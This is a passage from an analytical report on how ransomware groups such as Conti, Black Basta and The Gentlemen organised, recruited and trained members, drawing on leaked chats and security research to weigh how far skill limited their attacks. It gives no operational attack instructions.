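The agreement among these researchers is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they all studied the same leak from one group, and Whelan and Bright also helped write two of the later papers on it. Conti's hierarchy is well established, but other ransomware groups may be organized differently.

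### Whom people asked for help

Messages sometimes reveal how work moved between people. In a chat that Arctic Wolf's *Conti Ransomware* examines, a member called mushroom had to deliver something to another, bentley, on the instructions of a third, target. This shows that target could assign work to mushroom and that bentley received the result, but not how much any of them knew.

Manatova and Camp tried to separate these relationships by labelling one-to-one messages as signs of authority, routine work, mentorship or friendship. Mentorship meant asking for help and giving advice based on expertise, so it comes closest to showing who had knowledge others lacked.

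In their example of a mentorship message, a member asked whether Conti had anyone who dealt with a particular company's software. He apologised in case he had the wrong person, because he didn't know whom to write to. The group may well have had the expertise, but it was little use to him until he found the right colleague. An adviser able to answer questions on any subject would have removed that difficulty, even if it knew no more than Conti's own specialists.

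A later paper, *The organizational anatomy of cybercrime* by Manatova, McGrath and Camp (2026), examines how Conti's structure affected its resilience. Cornell and colleagues describe it as grouping messages into conversations, with a manual check on how well the grouping worked, and using the conversations to measure the strength of ties in a single network. The ties have no direction, which is reasonable for studying how a group holds together, but they don't show who was asking and who was answering.

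The Gentlemen's chats contain a clearer case, in which a productive attacker still relied on other people for part of what he needed. According to Check Point Research, qbit did hands-on work in many of the group's attacks but often asked for tools, manuals and guidance. zeta88 maintained the shared collection of tools.

### Whose removal would have hurt most

Researchers often look for key people by counting each person's connections, a measure called degree centrality. Gray and colleagues found that Conti's five most central members were defender, stern, buza, mango and bentley. All were managers who controlled things like payments, developers and software builds.

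Bulk messages inflate this measure. In Cornell and colleagues' data, the median user ID wrote to only two others over the whole record. Defender mass-mailed the instructions for changing servers, and one such announcement could make him look far better connected than a specialist who worked closely with three colleagues.

The damage from losing someone depends on how much work stops and how long the group takes to replace them:

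*loss = share of work that stops × time to find a replacement*

Suppose a group can't work without an administrator but can replace one in a week. If the administrator leaves, the group loses a week's work. If a specialist needed for a quarter of attacks leaves and takes 20 weeks to replace, the group loses the equivalent of five weeks' work. The administrator would probably have sent many more messages, even though losing the specialist sets the group back further.

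In August 2022 the US State Department asked for information on five Conti members, known as dandis, professor, reshaev, target and tramp. None of them is among the group's five most central correspondents. Gray and colleagues describe them as highly technical managers who dealt with matters such as ransomware builds, access to victims and negotiation, and think officials probably chose them for their value to the group. Investigators also have to consider whom they can hope to identify, so the list doesn't reflect importance alone.

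Importance also changed over time. Sadewo, Bright and colleagues, in *Managing Conti* (2026), divided 287 user IDs into nine upper managers, nine middle managers, 81 staff, and 188 affiliates or people they couldn't place. They used a relational event model, which estimates how likely one person is to message another at a given moment:

*rate of messages from A to B = baseline rate × exp(effects of their ranks and other features)*

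An effect of 0.7 for upper managers as senders, for example, would mean that they wrote about twice as often as otherwise similar people. With 287 IDs there are 82,082 possible pairs of sender and receiver at any moment, so the researchers compared each real message with only a sample of the possible messages that nobody sent. They estimated the effects separately for four periods.

Conti's upper managers were very active at first and later withdrew from routine communication. Middle managers stayed active through most of the record and wrote to one another and to other ranks. If the upper managers had handed their work to middle managers, removing a middle manager would have caused more immediate trouble in the later periods. But the upper managers may have moved to a more private channel instead.

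The nearest thing to an experiment came in January 2022, when stern went silent. Check Point Research reports trouble with wages over the following weeks. A few days before the leak, a manager told staff to take two or three months off, citing the bosses' absence and public attention. Stern had paid many people directly and managed most of the expenses, so his disappearance would have cut off money even if everyone else still knew how to do their jobs. The leak site nevertheless kept adding victims. His effect can't be isolated because too much else was happening, including Russia's arrests of members of a rival group, also in January.

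Conti dropped its name a few months later. Tech Newsday (2022) reports that researchers at the security company AdvIntel expected a looser coalition to replace it, with some parts independent and others working inside different ransomware groups. Manatova and Camp distinguish between keeping one function going, keeping the whole operation going, and surviving long-term as conditions change. Conti failed to keep the whole operation going, but many of its people kept working elsewhere and presumably took their skills with them, so ending a brand does much less damage than losing people who are hard to replace.

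### From a payroll to nine accounts

Cardiet puts Conti's payroll at roughly 100 people, and mango alone listed 81. The Gentlemen's leaked chats have nine active accounts. The Gentlemen listed about 332 victims in the first five months of 2026, at least 66 a month, while Conti had at least 700 in around two years, or roughly 30 a month. The counts may be based on different definitions of a victim, and Conti went after large companies. Even so, the smaller group doesn't seem to have been less productive.

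The gap in size is partly because the two counts cover different things. Conti's payroll included people who built and maintained several kinds of malicious software, and its managers also planned a cryptocurrency exchange and a social network for criminals. Most of The Gentlemen's nine visible members were attackers or their partners, and mango's budget would not have covered most of them. There were also more people behind those nine accounts.

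But zeta88 does seem to have done work that Conti divided among whole departments. He built the ransomware and the affiliate panel, ran the servers, assigned victims to teams of two or three, and managed negotiations and payments. Check Point Research found that he also carried out attacks himself. A group like this needs fewer skilled people, but the person running it needs a wider range of skills than almost anyone at Conti. Losing him would probably have disrupted the group more than losing any single manager would have disrupted Conti, unless several people were using his account.

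The Gentlemen also bought work from outsiders. One supplier, Mamba, sold them access to organisations, and qbit brought in others. The Center for Internet Security's *The Conti Leaks* points out that buying such access lets affiliates attack more victims. Much of the software The Gentlemen used was publicly available, so outsiders had already done some of the programming.

Conti made similar purchases despite its size. Krebs on Security (2022) describes its months-long effort to get a licence for a commercial security-testing product sold only to vetted customers. Conti spent $60,000 on the licence, nearly five months' wages for mango's research team. One member also pressed his manager for subscriptions to business databases, which would have helped the group research victims.

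On this evidence, smaller teams mostly indicate that groups get more of the skill they need from outside products and suppliers. An attack may take as much skill overall as before, but each affiliate needs less of it. The Gentlemen let affiliates keep 90% of a ransom, but people who worked on the same attack split that share. Three equal partners would get 30% each, so a skilled attacker has a good reason to work alone when he can.

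None of this rules out a real fall in the skill required. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a case in which a supplier disappeared and the group had to manage without it. If attacks continued at the same rate, the supplier's skill probably wasn't essential. If they stopped, the group had been buying a skill it didn't have.

### Routine work and rare expertise

Gray and colleagues conclude that ransomware operations revolve around mundane tasks and that Conti's most important members were the managers who oversaw the work, paid salaries and approved expenses. They agree with *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, an earlier paper by Collier, Clayton, Hutchings and Thomas that stresses the dull work of maintaining criminal infrastructure.

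Mango's budget and the presence of administrators at stage after stage both fit this view. The amount of office talk that Ruellan and colleagues found also fits it, even allowing for the bias in their sample. A programmer who thinks he is writing advertising software can contribute usefully if someone else divides up the project.

That "someone else" needs skill too. *The cybercrime industry* describes the puzzle of how criminals who deeply distrusted one another built a specialised industry. A Conti manager had to coordinate people who concealed their identities and sometimes didn't know what they were working on. In September 2020 someone at Conti messaged 64 members seeking experience in project management and running programming teams, which suggests that such experience was scarce. The routine-work view is therefore more persuasive about how people spent their days than about how easy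 the work was.

The opposing view is that a group depends on a few experts. Ruellan and colleagues cite research by the blockchain company Chainalysis suggesting that a small number of affiliates carry out a large number of attacks, often for several ransomware services. Check Point Research's data on The Gentlemen show a similar concentration. Its analysts collected ransomware samples from 29 attacks, each containing a contact ID for the affiliate responsible, and found only eight IDs. A count of their list gives ten attacks for the busiest ID, seven for the next and four for zeta88's, so three IDs account for 21 of the 29.

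This is a small sample from a group that had publicly listed 412 victims, and it covers only attacks whose software reached public collections. Several people may share an ID, and an affiliate can be prolific because he has more time or more money to buy access, rather than more skill.

The two views are partly about different things. How much of the labour a task takes up is a poor guide to how often it causes an attack to fail. Suppose that an attack needs a successful intrusion, working servers and a successful negotiation, with chances of 20%, 95% and 90%. If the three are independent, the chance of getting paid is:

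*0.20 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 17.1%*

Perfectly reliable servers would raise this only to 18%, even if running them took most of the staff, while doubling the chance of a successful intrusion would raise it to 34.2%. These numbers are made up, but Conti's reluctance to give its intruders a holiday suggests that the group felt short of people for intrusion, among other steps.

Technical skill was a modest part of the total work, but it was probably a major limit on the number of successful attacks. An AI system that took over every job on mango's list would have saved Conti about $146,000 a month, less than its usual 20% cut of a single $1 million ransom. The attack teams would still have had to do the break-ins.

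## Tracing how recruits learned the work

Conti was always hiring. Krebs on Security (2022) quotes reports in which mango told stern that the group had 62 salaried staff on 18 July 2021 and 87 twelve days later, with more recruits on the way. New hires had to become useful quickly, and the chats show some of the ways Conti managed this.

### Finding and testing recruits

Conti looked for programmers in the ordinary job market. According to Check Point Research, stern forbade recruiters to advertise developer jobs on legitimate sites, so they got unauthorised access to a large Russian site's collection of CVs and emailed candidates directly. One applicant said he had been programming since 1980. The recruiters complained about having to sift through so many unsuitable people. Staff could also recommend a programmer, and received a bonus equal to the newcomer's second salary payment if he lasted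 more than a month.

Conti also used criminal forums to recruit intruders and system administrators. Candidates contacted a temporary account for an interview, and one of these accounts was used only to test administrators. Those who passed got a permanent account. The evidence for a programming test comes from an American indictment of people behind Trickbot, a malware operation that shared members with Conti. Gray and colleagues found Conti's recruiting methods consistent with those described in the indictment.

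Conti's recruiters removed the candidate's name from the CV, passed it to the specialist who would supervise him, and carried questions and answers between the two, so they didn't need to understand the work. This protected identities, though a web search for the candidate's past jobs was sometimes enough to reveal him. It also meant Conti still relied on its own experts to recognise a good candidate.

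*Inside ransomware groups* (Phipps and Nurse, 2026) compares Conti with two other large groups, LockBit and BlackCat, using 551 published sources. It reports that joining Conti involved an interview and may have required another criminal to vouch for the candidate. BlackCat also interviewed its affiliates. Some accounts of LockBit describe a programme open to nearly anyone who paid, while others, based partly on LockBit's own statements, describe heavy vetting and a demand for proof of past work.

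LockBit had an obvious reason to sound selective, but it also justified its vetting by saying that people were constantly trying to hack and harm it. Asking applicants for a record of past crimes was partly a way to keep out police and researchers. A group may therefore demand experience because it needs to trust the applicant, even when the job could be learned in a month.

Recruits learned little from these steps. Most of the programmers had already trained at universities and in legitimate jobs, so Conti only had to find them.

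### What recruits heard about the job

Many candidates had little idea whom they would be working for. In one interview, a manager told a prospective programmer that the company mainly made software for penetration testers, who break into clients' networks with permission to find weaknesses. Gray and colleagues quote a recruiter, viper, who told a developer a similar story, called the work remote and "specific", and then admitted that it included writing hacking software. Staff wondered why they were paid in cryptocurrency and why nobody would name their employer. Gray and colleagues found no sign that Conti hid behind front companies, so managers had to come up with explanations themselves.

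Stern told a colleague that a programmer might spend many hours on a single module without understanding the whole project. When the programmer realised what it was for, Stern said, Conti offered him a raise, and he usually stayed because nothing bad had happened to him. Stern gave no figures, and he would have been less likely to hear about people who simply stopped answering messages. But the case of the programmer who thought he was working on advertising software fits this pattern.

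Managers can teach less to recruits they are deceiving. Conti deliberately left some of its programmers much like the ones Naur described, who had the code but not the understanding behind it. Conti's programmers could manage if their modules were small and well specified, but someone else then had to know how the modules fitted together and notice when a sensible-looking change would cause trouble elsewhere.

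### Learning on the job

New members met a team leader who gave them their tasks, according to WIRED's *The Workaday Life of the World’s Most Dangerous Ransomware Gang*. A manager called revers told one recruit that he would hold a planning meeting that evening and assign him to a team. Each group on the attack side had one or two leaders.

Some jobs needed little more than a briefing. Bentley told a tester called idgo that the job was to check files by a fixed procedure, report any faults to the colleague responsible, and repeat this through the shift. Bentley described the work as "generally not difficult, but monotonous". Krebs on Security calls idgo a new hire, but idgo replied to Bentley that he had started at Conti as a tester a year earlier. The short briefing may have been enough because idgo already knew most of the work.

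Émilio Gonzalez, a security researcher who reconstructed Conti's Rocket.Chat conversations, told WIRED that the intruders' channel for each victim had two to four participants, who differed in seniority and responsibilities. A junior member could watch an experienced one work on a real network. This looks like an apprenticeship, but the group may have mixed people this way only to divide the work.

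Silent Push's *Consequences* notes that the 2022 leak also contains coaching tips from senior to junior staff, along with links to training videos and openly available tools. Team leaders sometimes held end-of-year reviews, in which they told people how to improve and recommended training. Managers also fined people for poor work, but a recruit learns from a fine only that something was wrong, not how to do it better.

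Most working relationships on Jabber were probably too brief for much coaching. In the data that Cornell and colleagues analysed, the typical sender wrote only five messages to a given recipient over the whole record, while the busiest sender wrote 6,601 to one person. But the attack teams used the other server, and some of them shared an office.

| Stage | Knowledge in writing | What a person had to do |
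|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Advertisement or email, often vague | Find candidates and answer their questions |
| Selection | CV and, at Trickbot, a programming test | Judge whether the candidate was good enough |
| Induction | Manuals and a description of duties | Explain the job and assign a team |
| Supervised work | Manuals, videos and lists of faults to fix | Choose tasks and deal with the unexpected |
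| Correction | Test results and fault reports | Say what was wrong and how to improve |

Conti could easily copy the written material for any number of recruits, but the work in the last column took an experienced colleague's time. Some of it was easy to put into words, such as whom to send a report to. Judging whether a piece of work is good enough is closer to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, though for software a test can often give a clear answer. A programmer can learn a good deal alone by running his code and seeing it fail. An intruder gets less practice of this kind, because a mistake in a victim's network may end the attack.

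### The training files leaked in 2021

On 5 August 2021 someone called m1Geelka posted an archive containing part of Conti's training material on a Russian-language criminal forum. The Record's *Disgruntled ransomware affiliate leaks the Conti gang's technical manuals* counts 37 text files of instructions in the archive, whose Russian name translates roughly as "Manuals for hard workers and software". ITPro's *Resentful hacker exposes Conti ransomware gang’s tools* reports that Vitali Kremez, who ran the security company AdvIntel, judged the material genuine.

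Flashpoint's *Disgruntled Conti Affiliate Leaks Ransomware Training Documents* explains that the files were for new affiliates. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research arm, translated all of them and found the instructions detailed and easy to follow. One of the researchers, Azim Khodjibaev, says in Dark Reading's *Translated Ransomware Playbook Gives Rare Insight into Gang's Operation* that Conti was aiming for relatively unskilled recruits because its model "relies on quantity of participants".

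The writers expected readers to know Russian and be comfortable with computers, but apparently not much more, since they even explained how affiliates should set up their own machines. The files also refer to team leaders, chats and conferences, so the writers expected readers to have colleagues. A stranger who downloads the archive doesn't get access to those people or discussions.

Cisco Talos concluded that someone with relatively little experience could follow the manuals and compromise a large company's network. This is an expert opinion based on reading the manuals, and experts often overlook steps that would confuse a beginner. Collins's laser builders also had correct instructions, but those were not enough on their own. Testing the opinion would require watching beginners follow the manuals on a practice network, with no team leader to ask.

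The evidence about m1Geelka is also inconclusive. Cisco Talos describes a young, low-ranking member who was interested in IT and claimed not to be a penetration tester. Accounts of the money differ. M1Geelka claimed that Conti hadn't paid, while Dark Reading reports a payment of $1,500 for taking part in an attack. Flashpoint says $1,500 was the advertised starting salary, and that m1Geelka retorted that Conti usually charged affiliates that amount for the training package.

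The figure seems most likely to have come from an advertised salary, because WIRED gives $1,500 to $2,000 a month as normal pay for Conti's programmers. Phipps and Nurse say that Conti paid its affiliates a set wage, but the ransom splits that Gray and colleagues traced show that some attackers earned a share. Conti probably had both kinds of attacker and wrote the manuals for those on a wage, who cost less.

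The 2021 leak is a poor test of what happens when knowledge becomes freely available. The Record found little in it that would surprise security researchers, since ransomware groups had used the same basic methods for years. Conti's writers had also taken much of their text from public sources, including an existing Russian manual. M1Geelka claimed to have released less than 30% of the material and to have held back the more important files. If no wave of new attackers followed, it could be because most of the leaked material was already public, or because the useful part stayed private.

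Conti's own recruiting is more informative. It had the complete manuals all along but was still advertising for experienced intruders in late 2021. It might only have wanted people who could start work immediately, but it clearly didn't think a willing beginner with a manual was always an adequate substitute.

### What happened when ransomware code became free

Leaks of the ransomware itself are a better natural experiment, because they gave outsiders something that had been expensive to produce. Some leaks contained source code, which a programmer can alter. Others contained a builder, a program that lets users customise a copy of the ransomware through menus, without any programming. The builder for Babuk, a group that emerged in 2021, leaked that June, and its source code leaked in September. Conti's source code leaked in 2022, and TechRadar's *Conti ransomware source code leaked by Ukrainian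 researcher* warned at the time that new groups might adopt it.

SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, identified ten ransomware families based on Babuk's leaked source code, according to The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 'Babuk' imitators*. SentinelLABS's *Hypervisor Ransomware* says that the leaked code lets attackers target Linux systems when they might lack the expertise to build a working program themselves. The leak therefore reduced the skill needed for one part of the job, writing the ransomware.

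A new name doesn't always mean a new group, though, because experienced criminals can also use leaked code. Cisco Talos points out that this may lead investigators to blame someone else. Anyone can also reuse a famous name, with or without the code. In early 2025, Allender and Sirokova (2025) came across a channel named Babuk Locker, more than three years after the original group had shut down.

The newcomers mostly appear to operate on a smaller scale than the original groups. In August 2023, Cisco Talos found that several actors using leaked code or builders demanded ransoms of between $3.50 and $4,390, whereas well-known groups typically demanded millions. The table compares these actors with another newcomer that used leaked code and with Black Basta, which had people from Conti. The Black Basta figures come from Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak*.

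| Newcomer | What it started with | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sirattacker, Shadow Men Team and similar actors | Leaked code or builders | Demands of $3.50 to $4,390 |
| RA Group, from April 2023 | Leaked Babuk source code | Four known victims when Cisco Talos first described it |
| Black Basta, from April 2022 | A former Conti team | More than 500 victims, and over $100 million in payments by November 2023 |

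The comparison exaggerates the difference. Cisco Talos counted RA Group's victims very soon after it appeared, while Black Basta's total covers nearly three years. Ransom demands also aren't income, and the well-known groups came to researchers' attention because they were successful. Black Basta's founders brought contacts and probably money from Conti as well as skill, so their success can't be credited to experience alone.

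Among the newcomers, Cisco Talos names five strains with low ransom demands. At least four belong to one family, Chaos, whose builder needs almost no programming. RA Group, another newcomer, adapted source code and attacked companies in manufacturing, insurance and pharmaceuticals. Those with the easiest software to use seem to have demanded the least, perhaps because they had no way into a large company. Cisco Talos suggests they may also have been cautious while testing new software.

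Ransomware was already growing before the leaks. *Showing the Receipts* puts total payments at $220 million in 2019 and over $1 billion in 2023. The estimate for 2021 is just over $600 million, so payments grew about 2.7-fold in the two years before most of these leaks and about 1.7-fold in the two years after. The estimates are rough and miss payments that victims concealed, but they show no sudden jump.

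Many small newcomers would be hard to detect from total payments, however. A thousand victims each paying the highest of those low demands would add $4.39 million, less than half a percent of $1 billion.

Linux systems were already a popular target, so some of the ten new families in the Babuk count might have appeared without the leak, using software that their developers wrote or bought. SentinelLABS notes that organised groups, including Conti and Black Basta, had adopted their own programs for Linux systems over the previous two years.

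Police action has a similar effect, because it puts experienced people out of work. Phipps and Nurse report that LockBit tried to recruit BlackCat's developers and affiliates after the FBI disrupted BlackCat. BlackCat was a rebrand of earlier operations and included former REvil members. A group that appears after a police operation may therefore consist of veterans, even if it uses leaked code and an unfamiliar name.

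To isolate the effect of a leak, a researcher could compare two kinds of target that were growing in popularity at a similar rate, only one of which the leaked code could attack:

*effect of leak = (change where the code works) − (change where it does not)*

Suppose new groups attacking the first kind rise from 5 to 15 a year, while those attacking the second kind rise from 5 to 11. The leak would then explain about four of the ten additional groups in the first case. A careful study would also exclude groups with known veterans and compare incomes. The Cisco Talos figures have no such control, so they show that people used the leaked code, but not how many of them would have stayed out without it.

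The leaked code was also likely to have a modest effect because affiliates could already get good software through ransomware-as-a-service. An affiliate who kept 80% of each ransom would earn only 25% more by keeping everything, and he would have to run the servers and the negotiation site himself. For an affiliate of The Gentlemen, who kept 90%, the gain would be about 11%. Someone who couldn't break into a company would gain nothing from free ransomware, because he would never get far enough to use it. The leaked code probably most helped attackers whom a service wouldn't accept, or who targeted individuals and small firms that a service would ignore.

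### The Gentlemen read Black Basta's chats

Ransomware groups have long learned from their rivals. When Conti was building its own program in mid-2020, its reverse engineers took apart software from another group, Maze, that some of Conti's affiliates were using. That work required specialists, but a leaked chat log is much easier to learn from, at least for someone who already does similar work.

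KELA found members of The Gentlemen discussing screenshots from the Black Basta leak, mainly to see how Black Basta first got into companies' networks and chose its victims. KELA concludes that they treated the leak as a practical playbook.

Chat logs are more useful than manuals for tracing how recruits learned the work because they record attempts that a colleague rejected, and sometimes the reason, as well as the approved method. In one Black Basta exchange, a member turned down a generic draft and described what he wanted instead. People usually learn this kind of judgement by working together, and the leak gave outsiders a written example of it.

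The Gentlemen still had trouble with the record. They were trying to work out which of two approaches Black Basta had used, a question a former member could probably have answered in a sentence. They were also experienced attackers who knew what to look for and could test an idea on their next target, so their interest in the record is weak evidence of what a beginner would get from it.

It is unclear whether reading leaked chats made The Gentlemen more successful. KELA attributed to the group about 10% of the victims that ransomware groups claimed worldwide between 1 January and 13 May 2026. But the group also offered affiliates unusually good terms, and total claims had risen 14.5% from the same period in 2025. Silent Push argued that Conti's leaked chats would be more useful to aspiring and less successful criminals than to defenders. The Gentlemen are good evidence that working criminals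 read such leaks, but not that aspiring ones become competent by reading them.

### Hard to learn, or easy to teach?

All this instruction could mean that ransomware work is hard to learn. It could equally mean that Conti had found a way to teach it to ordinary technical workers. The amount of instruction in the chats can't decide between the two, because it depends on how many people were learning:

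*total instruction = number of learners × instruction each one needs*

The total number of messages recruits needed to learn their jobs doesn't show how hard the work was, because it also depends on how many recruits there were. A hundred recruits who each need ten messages produce the same total as ten who each need a hundred. Conti's high staff turnover would have raised the total even if every job was easy.

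Low pay may have had the same effect. When Conti advertised jobs at $2,000 a month in July 2021, forum users complained that it was recruiting "galley slaves", and others told m1Geelka's audience that legal work paid better. Skilled people had better options, so those who accepted probably needed more help than the average technical worker.

It would be more useful to know how quickly a recruit stopped asking questions, and whether he could then handle an unfamiliar case alone. The network studies of Conti don't track how one person's questions changed over his first months. Many quieter members appear only briefly, which would make this hard to study, since someone who falls silent may have learned the job, moved to another server or left.

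The evidence favours the second reading for programmers and testers, who needed technical skill but very little that was specific to crime. Conti hired them from ordinary job sites, some worked without knowing what they were making, and bentley could describe a tester's duties in a few lines.

It is harder to tell how far Conti could train its own intruders. In May 2021 stern wanted about a hundred more recruits, most of them for the hacking teams, which suggests that he thought Conti could train juniors in large numbers. The manuals also suggest that it could. But Conti kept looking for experienced intruders, and the people working on a victim differed in seniority. Most likely, a junior could do useful work by following written steps while an experienced colleague chose the steps and took over when something unexpected happened. If so, Conti could train many more intruders than it could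 find already skilled, but only as many as its experienced staff had time to supervise.

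## Separating failures of skill from other failures

A recruit may fail at a task because he never learned it, or because he is exhausted, unpaid, stuck with bad software or worried about the police. In each case the attack stops and brings in no money. A knowledgeable adviser, human or AI, would solve only some of these problems.

### How to classify a failure

The most useful question about a failure is what single change would have turned it into a success. To answer it, an analyst can first establish what went wrong, at which stage, and who was doing the work, then look for a similar attempt that succeeded, either by the same person on another day or by a colleague with the same software. Whatever differed between the two attempts is the most likely cause. Knowing how the problem ended, and what anyone who explains it stood to gain, also helps.

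| What was missing | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An explanation solves the problem, and the person then copes alone | The person had done the same task before |
| Judgement in an unfamiliar situation | The person handles routine cases but not an odd one, even with instructions | Experienced colleagues make the same choice |
| Reliable software | Several users meet the same fault, and a new version ends it | The same version works for other people |
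| Time | Mistakes and delays increase when staff are few or tired | Extra time makes no difference |
| Money | Someone asks for a particular sum, and work resumes when it arrives | The group had the money and nobody sent it |
| Trust | Someone could help, but members refuse to involve them or fear a swindle | Members cooperate fully and still fail |
| Protection from arrest | Plans change soon after police action or press attention | The change began earlier |

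Only knowledge and judgement are skills of the person doing the work. Faulty software may reflect a developer's lack of skill, but the user can sometimes switch to a better supplier. The table has no row for management because bad managers usually cause a shortage of something else, such as time or money. An AI system might relieve a shortage of time by taking over dull work, but that wouldn't remove a skill barrier.

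A quarrel at Black Basta illustrates the method. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya et al., 2025) translates a complaint that gg, the group's leader, sent in November 2023 to hunter, who was in charge of recovering passwords. Hunter's side had failed with a batch on a Friday. The following Monday, gg offered a very high price for the same batch on a public forum, and hunter's side solved it at once.

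If gg was right, Friday's attempt failed for lack of money rather than skill. Hunter replied that he always put the group's work first and that the forum batch hadn't been there on Friday. If so, the two jobs were different and comparing them proves nothing. A weekend of extra computing time could also explain the result. Someone who saw only Friday's failure would probably have blamed a lack of skill.

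### Boredom, unpaid bills and careless payments at Conti

Conti lost low-level staff quickly. Krebs on Security describes repetitive work, modest pay and employees who complained of going days without sleep while managers ignored their requests for time off. Rival groups openly approached some of Conti's best people. Conti also dismissed many employees at once several times, as a precaution after its own security breaches.

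None of this suggests that the people who left were incompetent, and rivals approached some of them, which suggests that those people were skilled. A few probably were incompetent, though. Mango told stern that programmers who worked properly could earn $5,000 to $10,000 a month, so some of the badly paid may have been bad at the job. Turnover can also create a lack of skill, because a replacement has to learn what his predecessor already knew. A researcher would have to compare a team's errors before and after someone left to measure that effect.

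The unpaid bills are easier to classify. According to Krebs on Security, staff begged managers several times a week to pay overdue bills for servers and other services. In September 2020, an employee called Carter told stern that nobody had paid to renew an internet domain, and that Conti had probably lost control of infected computers as a result. In March 2021, the fund for these expenses was $1,240 short.

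Carter knew what needed paying and when, and Conti had the money, but managers failed to send it. Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million in confirmed and likely ransom payments to the group, although much of that went to affiliates. Mango saw a similar problem in August 2021, when he complained that Conti sometimes left victims without a reply for half a day, which made its affiliates nervous.

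Members were also careless about their identities. Gray and colleagues found that about $7.2 million had gone from addresses in the chats to two exchanges that verify their customers' identities. Two sets of four aliases appeared to share wallets, which linked people who were supposed to be separate.

Members who didn't hide their money may not have known how, but others did take steps to hide theirs, so the group had at least some of the relevant knowledge. Those who didn't may have thought they had little to fear. Jeremy Kirk of Intel 471 told Communications of the ACM that Russia lets professional cybercriminals operate as long as they cause no trouble at home. If members became more careful when arrest seemed more likely, complacency would be a better explanation than ignorance. Russia's arrests in January 2022 could help test this, though the leak ends only weeks later.

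### Black Basta's broken encryption and missing decryption

Black Basta reportedly had one software problem that let victims recover their files without paying and another that prevented victims who had paid from recovering theirs.

SRLabs' *Black Basta Buster* documents about as clear a failure of technical knowledge as the leaked groups provide, because the developers had misused a sound cipher. SRLabs researchers took apart a sample of Black Basta's ransomware from April 2023 and found a weakness in how it used the standard cipher, which made it possible to recover encrypted files. By December 2023 the group had changed its encryption and the recovery method no longer worked.

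The mistake doesn't seem to have held the group back much. *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal the gang's operations* (Paganini, 2025) cites an estimate from December 2023 that more than 90 of at least 329 victims (about 27%) had paid. Some victims could have recovered files for free during that period, but many presumably didn't know that.

The second problem is harder to diagnose. In a February 2025 statement quoted by Paganini, PRODAFT, like the leaker, accused some operators of scamming victims. It also rated the group's ransomware as less effective than its main rivals'. These failures differ in that an incompetent developer tries to repair the tool and can't, while a swindler doesn't try. It would help to know whether the same tool worked for other victims and whether anyone attempted a repair.

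The security company Forescout describes a case from LockBit's leaked conversations in which a Chinese manufacturer paid $6,000 to an affiliate called Iofikdis and then couldn't recover many of its files. Iofikdis first said that the boss was slow to reply, and later blamed the victim's security software. He had already been paid and had little reason to keep trying, so his excuses are almost no evidence of whether the files were recoverable.

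Two attacks on Russian public bodies are more informative, because LockBit forbade such attacks and had strong reason to undo them. In one, the administrator took over the conversation and supplied a free decryption tool with instructions, but it didn't work. He claimed that someone had sabotaged the attack to discredit him. In the other, the affiliate offered free help, also without success. Indifference probably doesn't explain either failure, which leaves faulty software, sabotage or a lack of knowledge.

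### Black Basta's disputes

Black Basta did run short of skill. In October 2023 gg called his colleagues' work excellent but complained that nobody could build a program to deliver it to victims without being detected by security products. By January 2024 he wanted a stronger programmer and had a particular Ukrainian in mind.

His colleague nn objected because members lived and worked together, and he did not want a stranger from the internet in the house. He said he would rather work remotely. The group lacked a skill and knew someone who might supply it, but distrust got in the way.

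Buying from outsiders was no easier. In April 2024 a technical adviser, chuck, called one supplier a swindler who had sent him rubbish and then stopped answering. Gg had also got something useless from the same person. Both men knew enough to recognise a bad product, but only once they had it, and a novice would have had even more trouble.

Gg's most bitter argument was with nickolas, who ran his own team of intruders and shared work with gg. In May 2024, nickolas said he wanted to train his team. Gg told him not to bother. He said the team had been there for years without learning anything worthwhile, and couldn't handle victims' networks as quickly or as well as gg's own people.

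Gg was bargaining, so his opinion of a partner's staff deserves some suspicion. But nickolas partly conceded the point when he said he was passing on very good networks because gg had more resources. He gained nothing by admitting this, though "resources" could mean the number of people as well as their ability.

The argument then turned to money. After 20% of each ransom went to pay for the ransomware, the two sides had been splitting the rest equally, at 40% each. Gg said that newcomers usually started at no more than 15% and worked up to 30%, and he threatened to revise nickolas's terms even for attacks already under way. On a $1 million ransom, the difference between 40% and 15% is $250,000. Nickolas answered that they had cooperated for more than three years and asked how anyone could deal with a partner who changed the terms on his own. The threat to the partnership came from gg's willingness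 to break a promise, which was a separate problem from the team's lack of skill.

Gg could also be casual about paying people. In November 2023 a member called w said he had no money and asked when payments would start. Gg sent him some within about five minutes. Gg evidently had the money but no regular system for paying it out.

Fear of arrest caused a deeper split. In May 2024 Black Basta attacked Ascension, an American hospital network, and the disruption made national news. Gg said the group had hit healthcare by accident and that he had handed over the decryption tool for free. But the security company eSentire thinks the attack may go back to November 2023, when gg learned that one possible target was a religious hospital and carried on. If so, he misjudged the political consequences rather than making a technical mistake.

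Gg then offered another programmer 5% of each payment plus a $100,000 bonus to write new ransomware in secret. He wanted to keep the plan from yy, Black Basta's existing programmer. He told those who knew about it that the new man was a much stronger programmer and that the group needed a new name before the authorities caught up with it. The second reason fits the timing better, since yy had been there for three years and the plan followed within days of the Ascension reports. But gg had been looking for a better programmer since at least January, so skill may also have contributed.

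Yoshikawa and colleagues report that police detained gg at the end of June 2024. Messages became less frequent from July, although gg had earlier described a two-month summer holiday as normal. Black Basta kept naming victims until January 2025. The chats leaked in February, so the leak can't explain why it stopped. PRODAFT blames internal conflict and says important members left for other groups, including Cactus.

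### The Gentlemen and their hosting provider

The break-in at The Gentlemen's hosting provider is hardly evidence that the group's members were poor intruders, since they were claiming many victims at the time. Attacking networks takes different skills from protecting one's own, and even a competent customer can suffer when a supplier fails.

This failure was most likely misplaced trust in the provider. A criminal group has fewer companies to choose from than a legitimate business, and it can't take one to court. But members may also have misunderstood how much of their data an intruder could reach. An earlier warning about the provider from someone in the group would suggest that they knew the risk and accepted it, while surprise afterwards would suggest that they didn't know.

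LockBit's case is clearer. *Inside LockBit* notes that the group stored its affiliates' passwords in readable form and that several affiliates had chosen passwords that were easy to guess. People who profit from other organisations' weak passwords know that weak passwords are dangerous, so these failures came from carelessness rather than a lack of knowledge.

### How many LockBit affiliates got paid

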